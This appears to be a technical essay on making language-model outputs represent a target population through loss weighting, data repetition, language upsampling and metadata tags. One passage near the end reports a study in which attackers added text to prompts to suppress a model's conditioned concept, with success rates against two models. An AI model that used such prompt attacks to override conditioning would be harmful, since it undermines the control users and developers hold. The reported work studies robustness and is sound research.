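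In the running example, a random batch of 20 documents has a 36% chance of containing none by older adults. When the batch does contain one, that document counts ten times. If the developer instead draws documents in proportion to their weights, about ten of the 20 will be by older adults. Let a be a group's share of the target and f its share of the corpus. If each document's gradient has size 1, the average squared gradient is

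- Σ a = 1 when the developer draws documents by weight
- Σ a²/f = 0.25/0.05 + 0.25/0.95 = 5.26 when the developer multiplies the loss.

This is the same factor by which the weights cut the effective sample size from 1,000 to 190. Noisier gradients require a lower learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step. In An and colleagues' simplest model, with the shares of the running example, the learning rate must stay below 0.2 with loss weights and below 2 with resampling. That model has a single parameter, and language model developers use much larger batches, so loss weights probably restrict the learning rate less in practice.

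Li, Zhang and colleagues favour loss weights for finding the best combination of test scores. Weights change only how strongly each kind of text affects the parameters, while changing the mixture also changes how much of that text the model sees. A developer with a population target, however, has already fixed the weights, so noise and memorisation matter more.

Repeating documents doesn't avoid the fading problem either. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues note that giving an example a whole-number weight is equivalent to repeating it that many times, and if the classes are separable, copies don't move the dividing line. Removing examples can move the line. When Byrd and Lipton deleted some of the images in one class, the network labelled more test images as the other class, and weighting did not undo this. But in the running example, deleting documents until the groups were equal would leave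 only 50 from each.

### How many repeats still help

Earlier work gave mixed guidance. In 2022, Hernandez and colleagues drew 10% of the training tokens from a small subset reused many times and the other 90% from fresh text. They found that intermediate amounts of repetition did the most damage, according to *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026). *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) criticises their design because every model received 300 billion tokens regardless of size, far too many for the small models and too few for the large ones. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes over a dataset were as useful as fresh data, and that further passes helped less.

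Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured this value more precisely. Suppose a model trains on D tokens in total, of which U are unique. They find the amount of fresh text, U_eq, that would have given the same loss on unseen text. The average value of a repeated token is then

η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U),

which is 1 if repeats are as good as fresh text and 0 if they are worthless. For two passes, η was between 0.87 and 1.02. It fell to one half after four or five passes when training used up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. With a fixed billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. These models are far smaller than today's leading ones, and the researchers used no weight decay, a form of regularisation that lowers the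 cost of repetition.

Showing the same block of text several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the repeats over the training run. Reordering the blocks within each pass changed the loss by less than 0.01 bits per byte.

A developer who wants more text from one group would repeat only that group's documents. Li, Gu and colleagues tested this with four kinds of text, filling the rest of the training run with fresh web pages. Mathematics worked best when shown about five times, and Wikipedia, code and medical text when shown fewer times. Text that the model predicted well could be repeated more, and the amount of unique text had almost no effect on this. Chai and Xiong found nearly the opposite when they trained on one source at a time, with repetition doing more harm to the more predictable sources. The fresh web text in Li and Gu's study may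 explain the difference. By contrast with that study, *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) found that larger datasets tolerate more repetition, but its models repeated the whole corpus.

None of these studies repeated the text of a demographic group, so a developer would have to run a pilot. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) show in *Repetition Mismatch* that a pilot can give the wrong answer. They mixed a small set of Wikipedia articles with web text and looked for the best share of each. For their largest model, a pilot with one sixteenth of the tokens missed the best share by 85 percentage points because it repeated the articles far less often than the full run would. When they also cut the set of articles to one sixteenth, the error was 10 points.

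In the running example, if every other document appears once, each older adult's document would have to appear 19 times for older adults to supply half of the training text. That is well beyond the range in which repeats are nearly as good as fresh text. A compromise would be to show each older adult's document four times and multiply its loss by 4.75 each time, which gives the same total weight. This should cause less noise than showing it once with a weight of 19, and less memorisation than repeating it 19 times, but it is untested.

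Heavy repetition can also bring back the fading, because the model can memorise the documents that the developer most wanted to count, and they then have little further influence on training. Suppose the model memorises the older adults' 50 documents, so that its penalty on the answer word falls from 0.69 to 0.05, while its penalty on the younger adults' documents stays at 0.69. Each group has a total weight of 500, so older adults' share of the weighted loss falls from 50% to 500 × 0.05 / (500 × 0.05 + 500 × 0.69), or about 7%.

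### Signs that the weights have stopped working

A developer can record each group's share of the weighted loss during training with little extra computation. A steep fall in the upweighted group's share, as in the example above, is a warning sign of memorisation, but some groups' text is also easier to predict. The developer should therefore hold out some of the group's documents, preferably by authors who don't appear in the training set. If the loss keeps falling on the training documents but rises on the held-out ones, the model is memorising. A small gap between the two losses doesn't rule out a problem, because in Chai and Xiong's experiments, repeating blocks in a row nearly closed the gap while making predictions of unseen text worse.

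A more direct check is to train a second model without weights and compare the two at regular intervals on prompts that leave the writer's age open. In the running example, the weighted model's share of yes answers should move towards 50% and stay there, while the other's stays near 32%. If the two shares separate and then converge, the weights' effect has faded, as in Byrd and Lipton's experiment. If they never separate, the weights may be too weak, or the labels may be wrong. The developer should repeat both runs with different random starting values, at least at a small scale, to see how large a difference chance produces. The comparison should use base models, because post-training can change whose answers a model gives.

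These curves show when the weights lose their effect, but they are less reliable for choosing between settings. Chai and Xiong warn that comparing intermediate checkpoints can put repetition schedules in the wrong order, and recommend comparing runs that have each finished their full training schedule.

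## Raising the share of underrepresented languages and domains

Older adults are hard to upweight because a crawled page seldom shows its writer's age. But software can usually detect a document's language, and developers often know that a document came from a code archive or a medical journal. Model builders therefore routinely raise the share of scarce languages and domains (kinds of text). They mostly do this to make a model work in more languages and subjects, not to describe the people who speak those languages.

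### Temperature sampling

Suppose a developer has 900 billion tokens in a common language, 90 billion in a second language and 10 billion in a scarce one, and can afford to train on 1,000 billion. Using every document once would give the scarce language 1% of training. Temperature sampling raises this by drawing from each language with probability

q = n^(1/τ) / Σ n^(1/τ),

where n is the number of tokens in that language, the sum runs over all languages, and τ (the temperature) is a number the developer chooses. At τ = 1 the shares are the natural ones, and as τ grows they approach equality. At τ = 3.33 the three corpora count as 7.7, 3.9 and 2.0 parts, which gives shares of about 57%, 28% and 15%. Training then draws 147 billion tokens from a corpus of 10 billion, so the model sees the scarce text about 15 times.

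| Sampling method | Common language: share (passes) | Second language: share (passes) | Scarce language: share (passes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shares (τ = 1) | 90% (1) | 9% (1) | 1% (1) |
| τ = 1.43 | 80% (0.9) | 16% (1.8) | 3.5% (3.5) |
| τ = 3.33 | 57% (0.6) | 28% (3.2) | 15% (15) |
| Equal shares | 33% (0.4) | 33% (3.7) | 33% (33) |
| UniMax, at most 6 passes | 47% (0.5) | 47% (5.2) | 6% (6) |

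Developers have used the temperatures in the table. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) lists 1.43 for the early multilingual model mBERT and 3.33 for two later ones, XLM-R and mT5. It also notes a weakness of the method, which is that one temperature has to set both the balance among the common languages and the repetition of the scarcest. In mC4, a multilingual web corpus, English has over 92,000 times as many characters as Yoruba. A model trained on a trillion tokens at τ = 3.33 would see the same text in the scarcest languages more than 100 times.

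The shares also depend on the unit used to count text. Lee, Qorib and colleagues (2026), in *Equity with Efficiency*, used τ = 1.21 for eleven Southeast Asian languages. They cite earlier measurements in which GPT-4's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, needed 11.7 times as many tokens for Burmese as for English. If the two languages had equal shares of the tokens, Burmese would supply only about 8% of the sentences. Chung and colleagues count characters instead, but that unit isn't neutral either, because Chinese needs fewer characters than English for the same sentence.

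### Capping the repeats

Chung and colleagues propose UniMax, which divides the token budget as evenly as possible without going through any language's corpus more than a fixed number of times. It starts with the scarcest language. In the example, an even split would give each language 333 billion tokens, or 33 passes through the scarce corpus. A cap of six passes limits the scarce language to 60 billion. UniMax then splits the remaining 940 billion evenly between the other two languages, which get 470 billion each. That is 5.2 passes through the second corpus, which is under the cap, so UniMax keeps this split.

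The second language therefore gets as much training as the common one, although its corpus is a tenth the size. The scarce language gets 6% of the training, less than half its share at τ = 3.33.

When Chung and colleagues heavily upsampled Yoruba, the smallest of their three models showed no obvious overfitting, the middle one showed weak signs and the largest showed clear signs. In a longer run, even the smallest overfitted. Earlier researchers may have missed the problem because they tested temperatures on smaller models or shorter runs. UniMax narrowed the gap in prediction error between English and Yoruba without signs of overfitting, and gave better results on a multilingual question-answering test.

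Like weighting with a weak classifier, upsampling multiplies labelling errors. An earlier audit found that only 40% of the documents labelled Marathi in a version of mC4 were well-formed Marathi, while 50% were in other languages and 10% weren't language at all. Removing documents with uncertain labels can make a scarce language even scarcer. Chung and colleagues kept only documents whose language the detector had identified with at least 95% confidence, which removed 6.1% of all documents but 86% of the Welsh ones.

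### Gains for scarce languages, losses for common ones

*Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) describes how the developers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a focus on Russian tested the trade-off before choosing a mixture. They trained models on nearly 50 billion tokens of Wikipedia text under four sampling methods and measured perplexity in each language. Perplexity is the exponential of the average penalty per token, so lower is better.

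| Sampling method | English | Russian | Arabic | Bulgarian | Scarcest language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shares | 7.37 | 5.68 | 6.17 | 6.59 | 3.86 |
| τ = 1.43 | 7.47 | 5.86 | 6.05 | 6.30 | 3.55 |
| τ = 3.33 | 8.42 | 6.01 | 5.88 | 5.92 | 3.22 |
| UniMax, at most 6 passes | 8.68 | 6.14 | 6.15 | 6.68 | 3.87 |

Temperature sampling helped the scarcer languages and hurt the common ones. The builders kept the natural shares because they cared most about English and Russian. Someone who cared about the scarcest language could reasonably choose the milder temperature, which achieved nearly half of the penalty reduction that τ = 3.33 did for that language and hurt English only a tenth as much.

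The builders write that UniMax also helped the languages with little text, but their figures show no gain for the language with the least text and a small loss for Bulgarian. They don't report repeated runs, so differences this small may be due to chance. English got worse under UniMax, from 7.37 to 8.68, which is much too large a change to dismiss as chance.

Adding more text in a language may not help much if its quality is poor. When the builders mixed a fixed amount of English with growing amounts of Russian from mC4, predictions of Russian kept improving. With Chinese, extra text beyond a certain point barely improved predictions of Chinese, and predictions of English worsened more than they had with Russian. The builders attribute this partly to the quality of mC4's Chinese pages and partly to how much Russian and Chinese each differ from English.

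The order of the training data also matters. The final model trained first on a mixture that was about 37% English and later on one that was about 70% English. A comparison model trained on over 70% English throughout did better on English tests at first, but the final model caught up and stayed ahead in the other languages. A developer can therefore raise the share of scarce languages early in training without necessarily ending up with a model that is worse at English.

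### How languages help and hinder one another

A model gets worse at predicting English when other languages replace some of the English in its training data, but text in one language can also improve predictions in another. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *ATLAS*, using 774 training runs on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters. To score the transfer from a source language to a target language, they trained a model on an even mix of the two and counted the tokens it needed to predict the target language as well as a model trained on 42 billion tokens of that language alone.

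If the mixed model needs 84 billion tokens, 42 billion of them are in the target language, so the source language neither helped nor hurt and the score is 0. The score is 0.5 if the model needs only 63 billion tokens and −0.5 if it needs 105 billion.

English was among the five most helpful sources for 19 of 30 languages, followed by French with 16. Languages interfere with each other on average, but less when they share a script, with an average score of −0.23 against −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Urdu and Pashto interfered with every other language in the comparison. Across all pairs, the scores in the two directions were only weakly correlated (−0.11), although related languages such as French and Spanish benefit each other about equally. Longpre and colleagues measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training signals.

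Another way to express the same thing is to ask how much text in its own language a model's performance is worth. Guo, Ren and colleagues do this in *Exploring Polyglot Harmony* (2025). They define a language's effective share as the number of tokens that a model trained only on that language would need for the same loss, divided by the total number of tokens in the mixture. Their formula is

effective share = r + (Σ α_j r_j) × (1 − e^(−ηr)),

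where r is the language's actual share, r_j the share of another language j, α_j the strength of the transfer from j, and η a constant that differs by language. Suppose that each α_j is 0.067 and η is 10. A language with an actual share of 10% then has an effective share of 13.8%, so the other languages add almost 40% to what its own text provides. At an actual share of 40% they add only about 10%. The formula gives an absent language no benefit at all, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't deal with languages missing from the corpus.

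A method called CLIMB uses this formula to choose shares. The developer first states how important each language is. CLIMB then finds the effective shares at which an extra token in any language would reduce the importance-weighted loss by the same amount. It searches for actual shares that come close to these while making the total effective share as large as possible. Estimating the constants takes six small training runs per language, or 96 for 16 languages.

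Guo and colleagues compared five ways of dividing a trillion tokens among 16 languages, using models with 1.2 billion parameters. CLIMB beat the natural shares on all 14 benchmarks and equal shares on 13. Equal shares beat the natural ones on nine, so even this crude upsampling often helps on such tests. The best shares gave more to simpler or scarcer languages in small training runs and more to linguistically complex languages in larger ones, which is another reason why a small pilot can mislead.

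A developer could set each language's importance in proportion to its number of speakers. The resulting mixture would still not match the population, because CLIMB minimizes the weighted loss. A language that is easy to learn, or that benefits a lot from text in other languages, may need a smaller share of the text than its share of speakers.

### Enlarging the model instead

Languages compete partly because a model has limited capacity, so a larger model reduces the conflict. Longpre and colleagues model the loss for one language as

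L = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β,

where K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters, D the number of tokens per language, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the training runs. They found φ = 0.11, which means that each added language makes somewhat greater demands on model size, and ψ = −0.04, which means that each language needs slightly less text of its own. By this formula, a developer who wants to serve four times as many languages without making any of them worse needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as many tokens in total. That is 32% fewer tokens per language, but 3.8 times as much computation.

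The formula assumes that every language gets the same number of tokens and does not account for repetition. For a language with only 10 billion tokens, the developer may not have even the reduced amount.

A developer who needs only one language can take an existing multilingual model and continue training it on that language. In Longpre and colleagues' tests with two-billion-parameter models, this worked better than training from scratch for runs of up to 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Scarce languages have far less text than that.

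Glocker, Kukk and colleagues combined the two approaches in *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025). They enlarged an English model from 180 million to 572 million parameters by copying its weights in a way that preserved its predictions. They then continued training on twelve languages, from Swedish, with 64 billion tokens, to Northern Sámi, with 75 million. For the models that learned all twelve at once, they used a version of UniMax with a cap of six passes.

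Enlarging the model barely changed its scores on grammar tests but clearly improved its predictions of whole paragraphs. For scarce languages, training the enlarged model on more English first often helped, because those languages had too little text to make use of the new parameters. The adapted models outperformed general multilingual models with up to 22 times as many parameters on eight of 13 languages, though all the general models outperformed them in English. Glocker and colleagues tested only small models, so the advantage over much larger ones may shrink.

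### Choosing the shares of domains

Developers face the same choice with domains, and some use an algorithm to make it. *DoReMi* (2023), an influential example, first trains a small reference model. It then trains a second small model, raising the weight of the domains this model predicts worst relative to the reference. The resulting weights set how often a large model sees each domain. On the Pile, they let a model up to 30 times larger than the small ones match the performance it would reach with the default weights, 2.6 times as fast.

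An algorithm like this has the same drawback as setting weights from each domain's current loss. If the model already predicts the writing of older adults as well as the reference does, their domain gets no extra weight.

*Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models*, which came up earlier as a way to weight whole domains, does have an explicit target, namely another model. Let p_k be the original share of domain k, and d_k the target model's average log probability per token on that domain minus the current model's. The new share is

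p_k × e^(d_k) / Σ p_j × e^(d_j).

Suppose a corpus is 80% web pages and 20% forum posts, and the target model's advantage is 0.2 on web pages and 1.0 on forum posts. The new shares are then 64% and 36%.

The researchers tested this with a 124-million-parameter model and 17 domains of the Pile. They had trained one target model themselves on a mixture with 75.6% code-related text, so they knew its true domain shares. The estimated shares were only 22% closer to that mixture than the Pile's own shares were, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. The method did better as a training recipe. It reduced a newly trained model's distance from the target from 4.93 to 3.42, while training the model to copy the target's predictions directly reduced it to 2.65.

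To describe a population, one could use a model trained on that population's text as the target. The 22% is a reason for caution in reading the resulting shares as a measurement of what the population writes. A target model can also have an advantage on a domain because it is larger, and *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* doesn't separate the two causes.

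### Competence in a language and representation of its speakers

Better predictions in a language don't imply better predictions of what its speakers think. Let q_l be the share of language l in training, and P(text | l) the distribution of the documents in that language. The model learns from the mixture

P(text) = Σ q_l × P(text | l).

Upsampling changes q_l but not P(text | l). Suppose the 1,000 documents of the running example are all in one scarce language. Showing each one 15 times gives 15,000 documents, of which 4,800 say yes. The share is still 32%, although 50% of the population would say yes. If some documents are translations from English, upsampling also gives more weight to English writers.

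Upsampling can still improve the answers when a model has learned too little of the language. Such a model may carry over opinions as well as grammar from other languages. If 10% of English documents say yes, a model that has seen little of the scarce language might answer close to 10% in that language, and more training on it would move the answer towards 32%. To reach 50%, the developer has to give older adults more weight within the language. With weights of 10 and 0.53 and 15 passes, training would repeat each older adult's document 150 times and each younger adult's about eight times, which makes memorisation more likely.

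In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested whether models that are better at a language also match its speakers' opinions better. They used Google's Gemma models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and three generations of OpenAI's "turbo" models, in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. A typical prompt asked the model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and report their answers. The prompts named no country, so only the language indicated who the people were. Another model labelled each imagined answer as for or against. The researchers then compared the share in favour on each topic with data from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

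Gemma models with higher scores on language benchmarks matched the survey more closely in all four languages. For the OpenAI models, the relationship was negative or statistically insignificant in every language except English. A model's consistency, meaning how similar its answers were when the same topic came up again, predicted the match better than its language ability did. All the models were less consistent than repeated samples of real respondents, especially outside English, so some of the apparent gains may come from answers becoming less random.

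The measure is also lenient. Rystrøm and colleagues compared how topics ranked by support, so a model could overstate support for every topic by 30 points and still get a perfect score. In their data, most pairs of countries have correlations between 0.7 and 0.95. A model that reproduced American opinion exactly would therefore match Danish opinion fairly well without having learned anything from Danes.

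None of this tests upsampling directly. The Gemma models differed in size, and the OpenAI models differed in several ways at once, including post-training, which mostly relies on English. The experiments that did change language shares measured prediction error or benchmark scores, not opinions. Taken as a whole, the evidence supports only the limited claim that competence and representation can improve together, as they did for Gemma, but that a developer can't infer one from the other.

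For a population that speaks several languages, the training shares don't need to match the population, because a user can choose the language of the prompt. Suppose 70% of a country speaks one language and 30% another, and a model gives "yes" a 40% probability when prompted in the first language and 60% in the second. Post-stratification weights these answers by the population shares, giving 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 60% = 46%, whatever mixture the developer used. The developer only has to give each language enough training for the model to learn what its writers say. The remaining error comes from differences between writers and other speakers within each language.

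As with weights, a developer can compare models trained with and without upsampling, here by asking both the same survey question in the scarce language. If the upsampled model predicts unseen text better but its answers are no closer to those of surveyed speakers, repeating the same documents more often is unlikely to help.

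## Tagging documents with their source and asking for a tag

A short survey question rarely shows its reader's age or the kind of site where an answer would appear. In conditional pretraining, the developer supplies this information by putting a metadata tag, such as a web address, in front of each document and training the model as usual. A user can then put the same tag in front of a prompt to get the kind of text that followed that tag in the corpus.

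In the running example, the developer would put "older adult" before 50 documents and "younger adult" before the other 950. Every document keeps its natural weight and appears once.

### How a tag changes the prediction

A model without tags has to infer a document's source from the text so far. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write its prediction as

P(y | c) = Σ P(y | c, f) × P(f | c),

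where c is the text so far, y the next token, and the sum runs over the possible sources f. In their example, the corpus mixes Wikipedia with the discussion site Reddit. A few sentences in Reddit's style raise the probability of Reddit, and the model continues in that style.

The same thing can happen by accident in a survey. Given only the question, the model in the running example gives a 5% probability that the writer is an older adult and predicts 32% yes. Suppose the prompt also mentions grandchildren, as do 30 of the 50 documents by older adults and 38 of the 950 by younger ones. That probability rises to 30/68, or 44%. If people who mention grandchildren answer like the rest of their age group, the prediction rises by 16 points, to 0.44 × 70% + 0.56 × 30% = 48%.

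With the tag "older adult", the prediction is 70% whether or not the prompt mentions grandchildren. The user can then combine the tags in the target's proportions:

P_target(text) = Σ a_f × P(text | f),

where a_f is the share of the target that belongs to source f. For a yes/no question this is post-stratification, and it gives 50%, as before. For longer texts, the user can generate 500 with each tag. Someone who wants to count readings, of which older adults had 10%, would generate 100 and 900 from the same model and get 34%. With weights, the developer would have to train a new model for each target.

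Tags add no evidence, however. The 70% still comes from 50 documents, so the standard error of the estimate for the target is 3.3 points, the same as with full weights.

Training also rewards the model only slightly for using a rare group's tag. Castillo and colleagues show that a condition, such as a tag, lowers the best achievable loss by the amount of information it adds about the next text beyond what the context already gives. In the running example, the tag reduces the average penalty at the answer word only from 0.627 to 0.611, so a model that ignored it would do only slightly worse. If older adults had written half of the documents, the tag would reduce the penalty by 0.082, five times as much. Showing a rare group's documents more often might therefore help the model learn its tag. Castillo and colleagues instead spliced their training documents, which makes the context less informative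 and the condition more useful.

### From preference tags to web addresses

Labels of this kind are older than today's large models. CTRL, a 2019 language model, used codes for features such as the source of a text, and later researchers tagged documents with their date or language.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues used tags to discourage unwanted text. They split 1.95 million documents from the Pile into sentences and scored each sentence with a classifier for toxic language. They then gave each sentence one of two tags, meaning roughly "good" and "bad". They trained a model with 124 million parameters on the tagged text and started its outputs with the "good" tag. Its text had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without tags.

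They also tried removing the low-scoring documents. This reduced unwanted text, but in two of their three tasks it damaged general ability more than any other method, measured by how far the model's predictions were from GPT-3's. Tagging has a similar advantage over deleting younger adults' documents to balance the groups, because the model still learns from all 1,000 documents.

Hubinger and colleagues proposed tagging every training text with its date and web address, so that a user could ask for an article from a particular reliable site on a particular day. They were mainly interested in future dates, but a date tag could also separate a country's opinions in 2019 from those in 2025. They recommended keeping the tags as genuine as possible, and making this obvious to the model, so that it doesn't treat an unusual tag as a mistake.

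### Web addresses as tags

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) tested address tags at a larger scale. Its method, MeCo, puts the name of the website before each document for the first 90% of training and leaves it out for the last 10%. The loss covers only the document, so the model is not trained to predict the tag.

A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks. A model trained without tags averaged 55.7% on the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so the tags reduced the data needed by a third. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment once, though they argue that the variation between runs should be small. The tags did not improve the prediction of unseen text, which matters more than the benchmarks for describing what people write. After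 160 billion tokens, perplexity was 13.3 with MeCo and 13.2 without tags, and it fell to 12.9 only in the longer run without tags.

Gao and colleagues also steered the trained model by putting a web address before the prompt. They invented a suitable address for each benchmark, such as one containing the words "fact quiz master" for a test of science knowledge. This raised MeCo's average score from 56.7% to 57.2% and barely changed the score of the model trained without tags. The effect was larger when the prompt contained no worked examples. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, MeCo scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with a trivia site's address, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts.

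The researchers also generated 4,096 short texts from each model and scored them for toxicity. Starting the text with Wikipedia's address lowered both models' scores compared with text generated without it, and MeCo's fell further. Testing whether the models reproduce Wikipedia's level of toxicity would also require scores for real Wikipedia pages, because a model's text can be less toxic than its source.

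### Tags that speed up training and tags that steer

Gao and colleagues got the same average, 56.7%, when they replaced each address with a random string. For benchmark scores, it seems enough that the tag shows which documents belong together. But steering with an invented address presumably depends on the meaning of the words in it.

*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of tag by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on each. Trained on 100 billion tokens without tags, the model averaged 46.7% on nine benchmarks. With full web addresses or a two-digit quality score as tags, it reached that level after 60 billion tokens. With detailed subject labels written by another model, it needed 80 billion. Neither a three-level quality score nor a set of 576 subject and format categories gave a noticeable gain.

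An age tag with two values would be coarser than any of these, but it could still work. Korbak and colleagues' labels also had two values, and they changed what the model wrote. Fan and colleagues measured how fast the model learned, and a tag must give a lot of information about each document to speed up learning. The tags that help most with speed may not be the best for steering. According to Fan and colleagues, an earlier study, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), found that topic and format tags gave better control over the output than web domains.

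Two of their results are reasons not to treat a benchmark gain as proof that the model uses the tag's content. Five empty tags, identical for every document, raised the average to 47.1%, close to the 47.3% reached with detailed subject labels. A model trained with both the address and the detailed quality score learned faster at first but ended no better than one trained without tags. This matters to a user who wants to ask for an age group and a country together, because the model has to respond to both.

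### Prompts without a tag

Many users will leave the tag out, and a model trained only on tagged text handles this badly. When Gao and colleagues tagged every document throughout training, the average score without tags fell to 50.3%. Adding a final phase without tags raised it to 56.7%. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* instead mixed 90% tagged and 10% untagged documents throughout training, so that developers can use any intermediate version of the model without tags. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, that kind of mixture scored slightly lower than a separate final phase, at 56.4%.

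These averages can hide a weakness with short prompts, which Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, found with artificial text. They generated strings of symbols from 32 grammars, each defined by five choices between two sets of rules. Half of the training strings carried a tag, which revealed none, one, three or all five of these choices. The researchers then gave each model the beginning of a string, without a tag, and checked whether its completion was grammatical.

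| Choices revealed by the tag in training | Prompt of 5 symbols | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no tags) | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| 1 | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| 3 | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| 5 | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Their explanation splits the prediction in the same way as Castillo and colleagues' formula. To complete a string without a tag, a model must estimate the tag, P(f | c), and make a prediction given the tag, P(y | c, f). Training with tags makes the second part easier to learn but gives the model less practice at the first. This weakness disappears when the prompt is long, because a long prompt reveals the grammar without a tag.

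Because survey questions are short, a user who asks a tagged model one without a tag may get a worse estimate of the corpus population than an untagged model would give. Supplying the tag avoids this problem. The developer might not notice the problem, because the average loss on untagged strings was practically the same for all four models, even at the fifth position. However, the grammars are far simpler than human language, and Gao and colleagues' models did well on untagged benchmark prompts. A developer could check by asking tagged and untagged models the same short questions.

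### Tags in a large model

Developers also use tags in large models, as in StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026). The model has 196 billion parameters, uses 11 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 17.2 trillion tokens. Each training text began with a readable line giving its content type (such as code, book, paper or web page), language, domain and source.

For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the loss included both the tag and the text. A model trained this way also learns how common each tag is in the corpus. A user would replace these proportions with those of the target population. StepFun then removed the tags from the loss but kept them in the input, assuming that the model had by then learned to use them and that training could focus on the text.

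The description of the tags doesn't compare the model with an untagged one, so it is evidence that tagging is practical at this scale but not that tagging helped. None of the four fields records anything about the author.

### A condition that the text cannot overwrite

A tag at the start of a prompt is ordinary text, and the text after it can weaken its effect. Castillo and colleagues built a model that receives the condition separately from the text. An encoder reads a list of features that the next stretch of text should or should not have. The part of the network that writes the text can use the encoder's output but can't change it. The list draws on 844 features, which the researchers derived from patterns of activity inside another language model.

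They trained a version with 3 billion parameters and tested whether its answers still showed a requested concept when an attacker added text to the prompt to suppress it. An AI judge scored how strongly the concept appeared. With damaging text found by an automated search, the model kept 88% to 92% of its original score. Two open models of similar size, with the concept described in the prompt, kept 26% and 19%.

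A closer comparison is an older open model that the researchers trained further to follow a concept given in its prompt. It kept 85% in the same test, so the separate channel made little difference there. A stronger attacker, which learned from repeated attempts, removed the concept in 21 of 47 cases for the older model and in 2 of 37 for the new one. The new model scored somewhat lower on knowledge tests (35.0% against 38.6% on MMLU), which Castillo and colleagues attribute to showing it the training data nearly ten times.

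Even without an attacker, a long survey interview could shift a model's estimate of the source, as the grandchildren did. A separate channel would keep the tag fixed while still letting earlier answers inform later ones. However, the 844 features mostly describe a text's content, not its author. The test also gives higher scores when a concept is strongly present, whereas describing a population requires the concept to appear at the right frequency. A model steered toward "support for the pension reform" might express it in every answer, which would not show how many people support it.

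### What these experiments measured

| Study | Tag | Benchmarks or prediction error | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | Good or bad | Similar ability to ordinary training | Unwanted text, such as toxic language |
| Gao and colleagues | Website | Same score with a third less data | Benchmark scores and toxicity |
| Fan and colleagues | Address, quality, subject | Same score with 20% to 40% less data for detailed tags | Not tested |
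| Higuchi and colleagues | Grammar rules | Same loss without tags, lower loss with them | Not tested |
| StepFun | Type, language, domain, source | No comparison | No comparison |
| Castillo and colleagues | Content features | Slightly lower than a similar model | Presence of requested concepts |

None of these experiments compared a tagged model's output with the answers or writing of a human group. Korbak, Gao and Castillo, each with colleagues, showed that a condition can change what a model produces, which is necessary but not sufficient for describing a population. A direct test would check whether a source's tag improves the model's predictions of unseen documents from that source. Higuchi and colleagues did this with artificial strings, and the correct tag lowered the loss substantially.

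### Tags for sites instead of authors

Even with perfect tags, a model reproduces P(text | f, S = 1), the distribution of collected text from source f. The tag "older adult" makes the model write like older adults who published, and no tag can make it represent those who didn't.

Most tags also record a website, and a website has many kinds of author. Suppose the 1,000 documents come from two sites, and older adults wrote 40 of the 100 on site A and 10 of the 900 on site B. If each age group says yes at the same rate on both sites, the answer is yes in 46% of the documents on site A and 30.4% of those on site B. Drawing only from site A gives 46%, and mixing in site B lowers that, so no mixture reaches the true 50%. This is because neither site has as large a share of older writers as the target population.

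A researcher who knows the age mix of each site can extrapolate to the target population. The share of older adults is 38.9 points higher on site A, and the share of yes answers is 15.6 points higher, which is 0.4 points of yes for each point of older adults. Older adults make up 40% of site A and 50% of the target, so the estimated share of yes answers rises by 4 points to 50%. But this calculation attributes the whole difference between the sites to age. If site A is a forum for pension campaigners, its members of all ages may say yes more often, and the estimate will be wrong.

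### Missing and false tags

Missing tags don't bias the prediction if they are missing at random. Suppose instead that older adults who say yes are less willing to state their age, so only 14 of their 35 documents carry the tag, compared with 12 of the 15 by older adults who say no. Prompting with the tag then gives a "yes" prediction of 14/26, or 54%, instead of 70%.

Developers also have to decide how to treat documents whose source they don't know. If they leave the tag out, these documents get mixed up with those whose tags they removed on purpose, and a prompt without a tag no longer represents the whole corpus. A separate label such as "unknown" avoids this, but it may cover a lot of text. Gao and colleagues tried tagging only the most common 2% of websites, which supplied 65% of their corpus, and labelled the other 35% of the text "unknown".

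False tags mix another group's text into the prediction. If 10 documents by younger adults, three of them with a yes answer, were also tagged "older adult", the prediction would be 38/60, or 63%. The error can be much larger for a rare group, because most of the documents a classifier flags may come from people outside the group, as in the earlier example.

### Tags and combinations that never occurred

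A user can prompt a model with any tag, including one that no training document had. Gao and colleagues invented an address and could use the benchmark's answer key to check whether it helped, but a user who invents the address of a pensioners' forum has no answer key to use. The output depends on what the model associates with the words in that address, so the tag works more like a persona prompt than a request for known documents.

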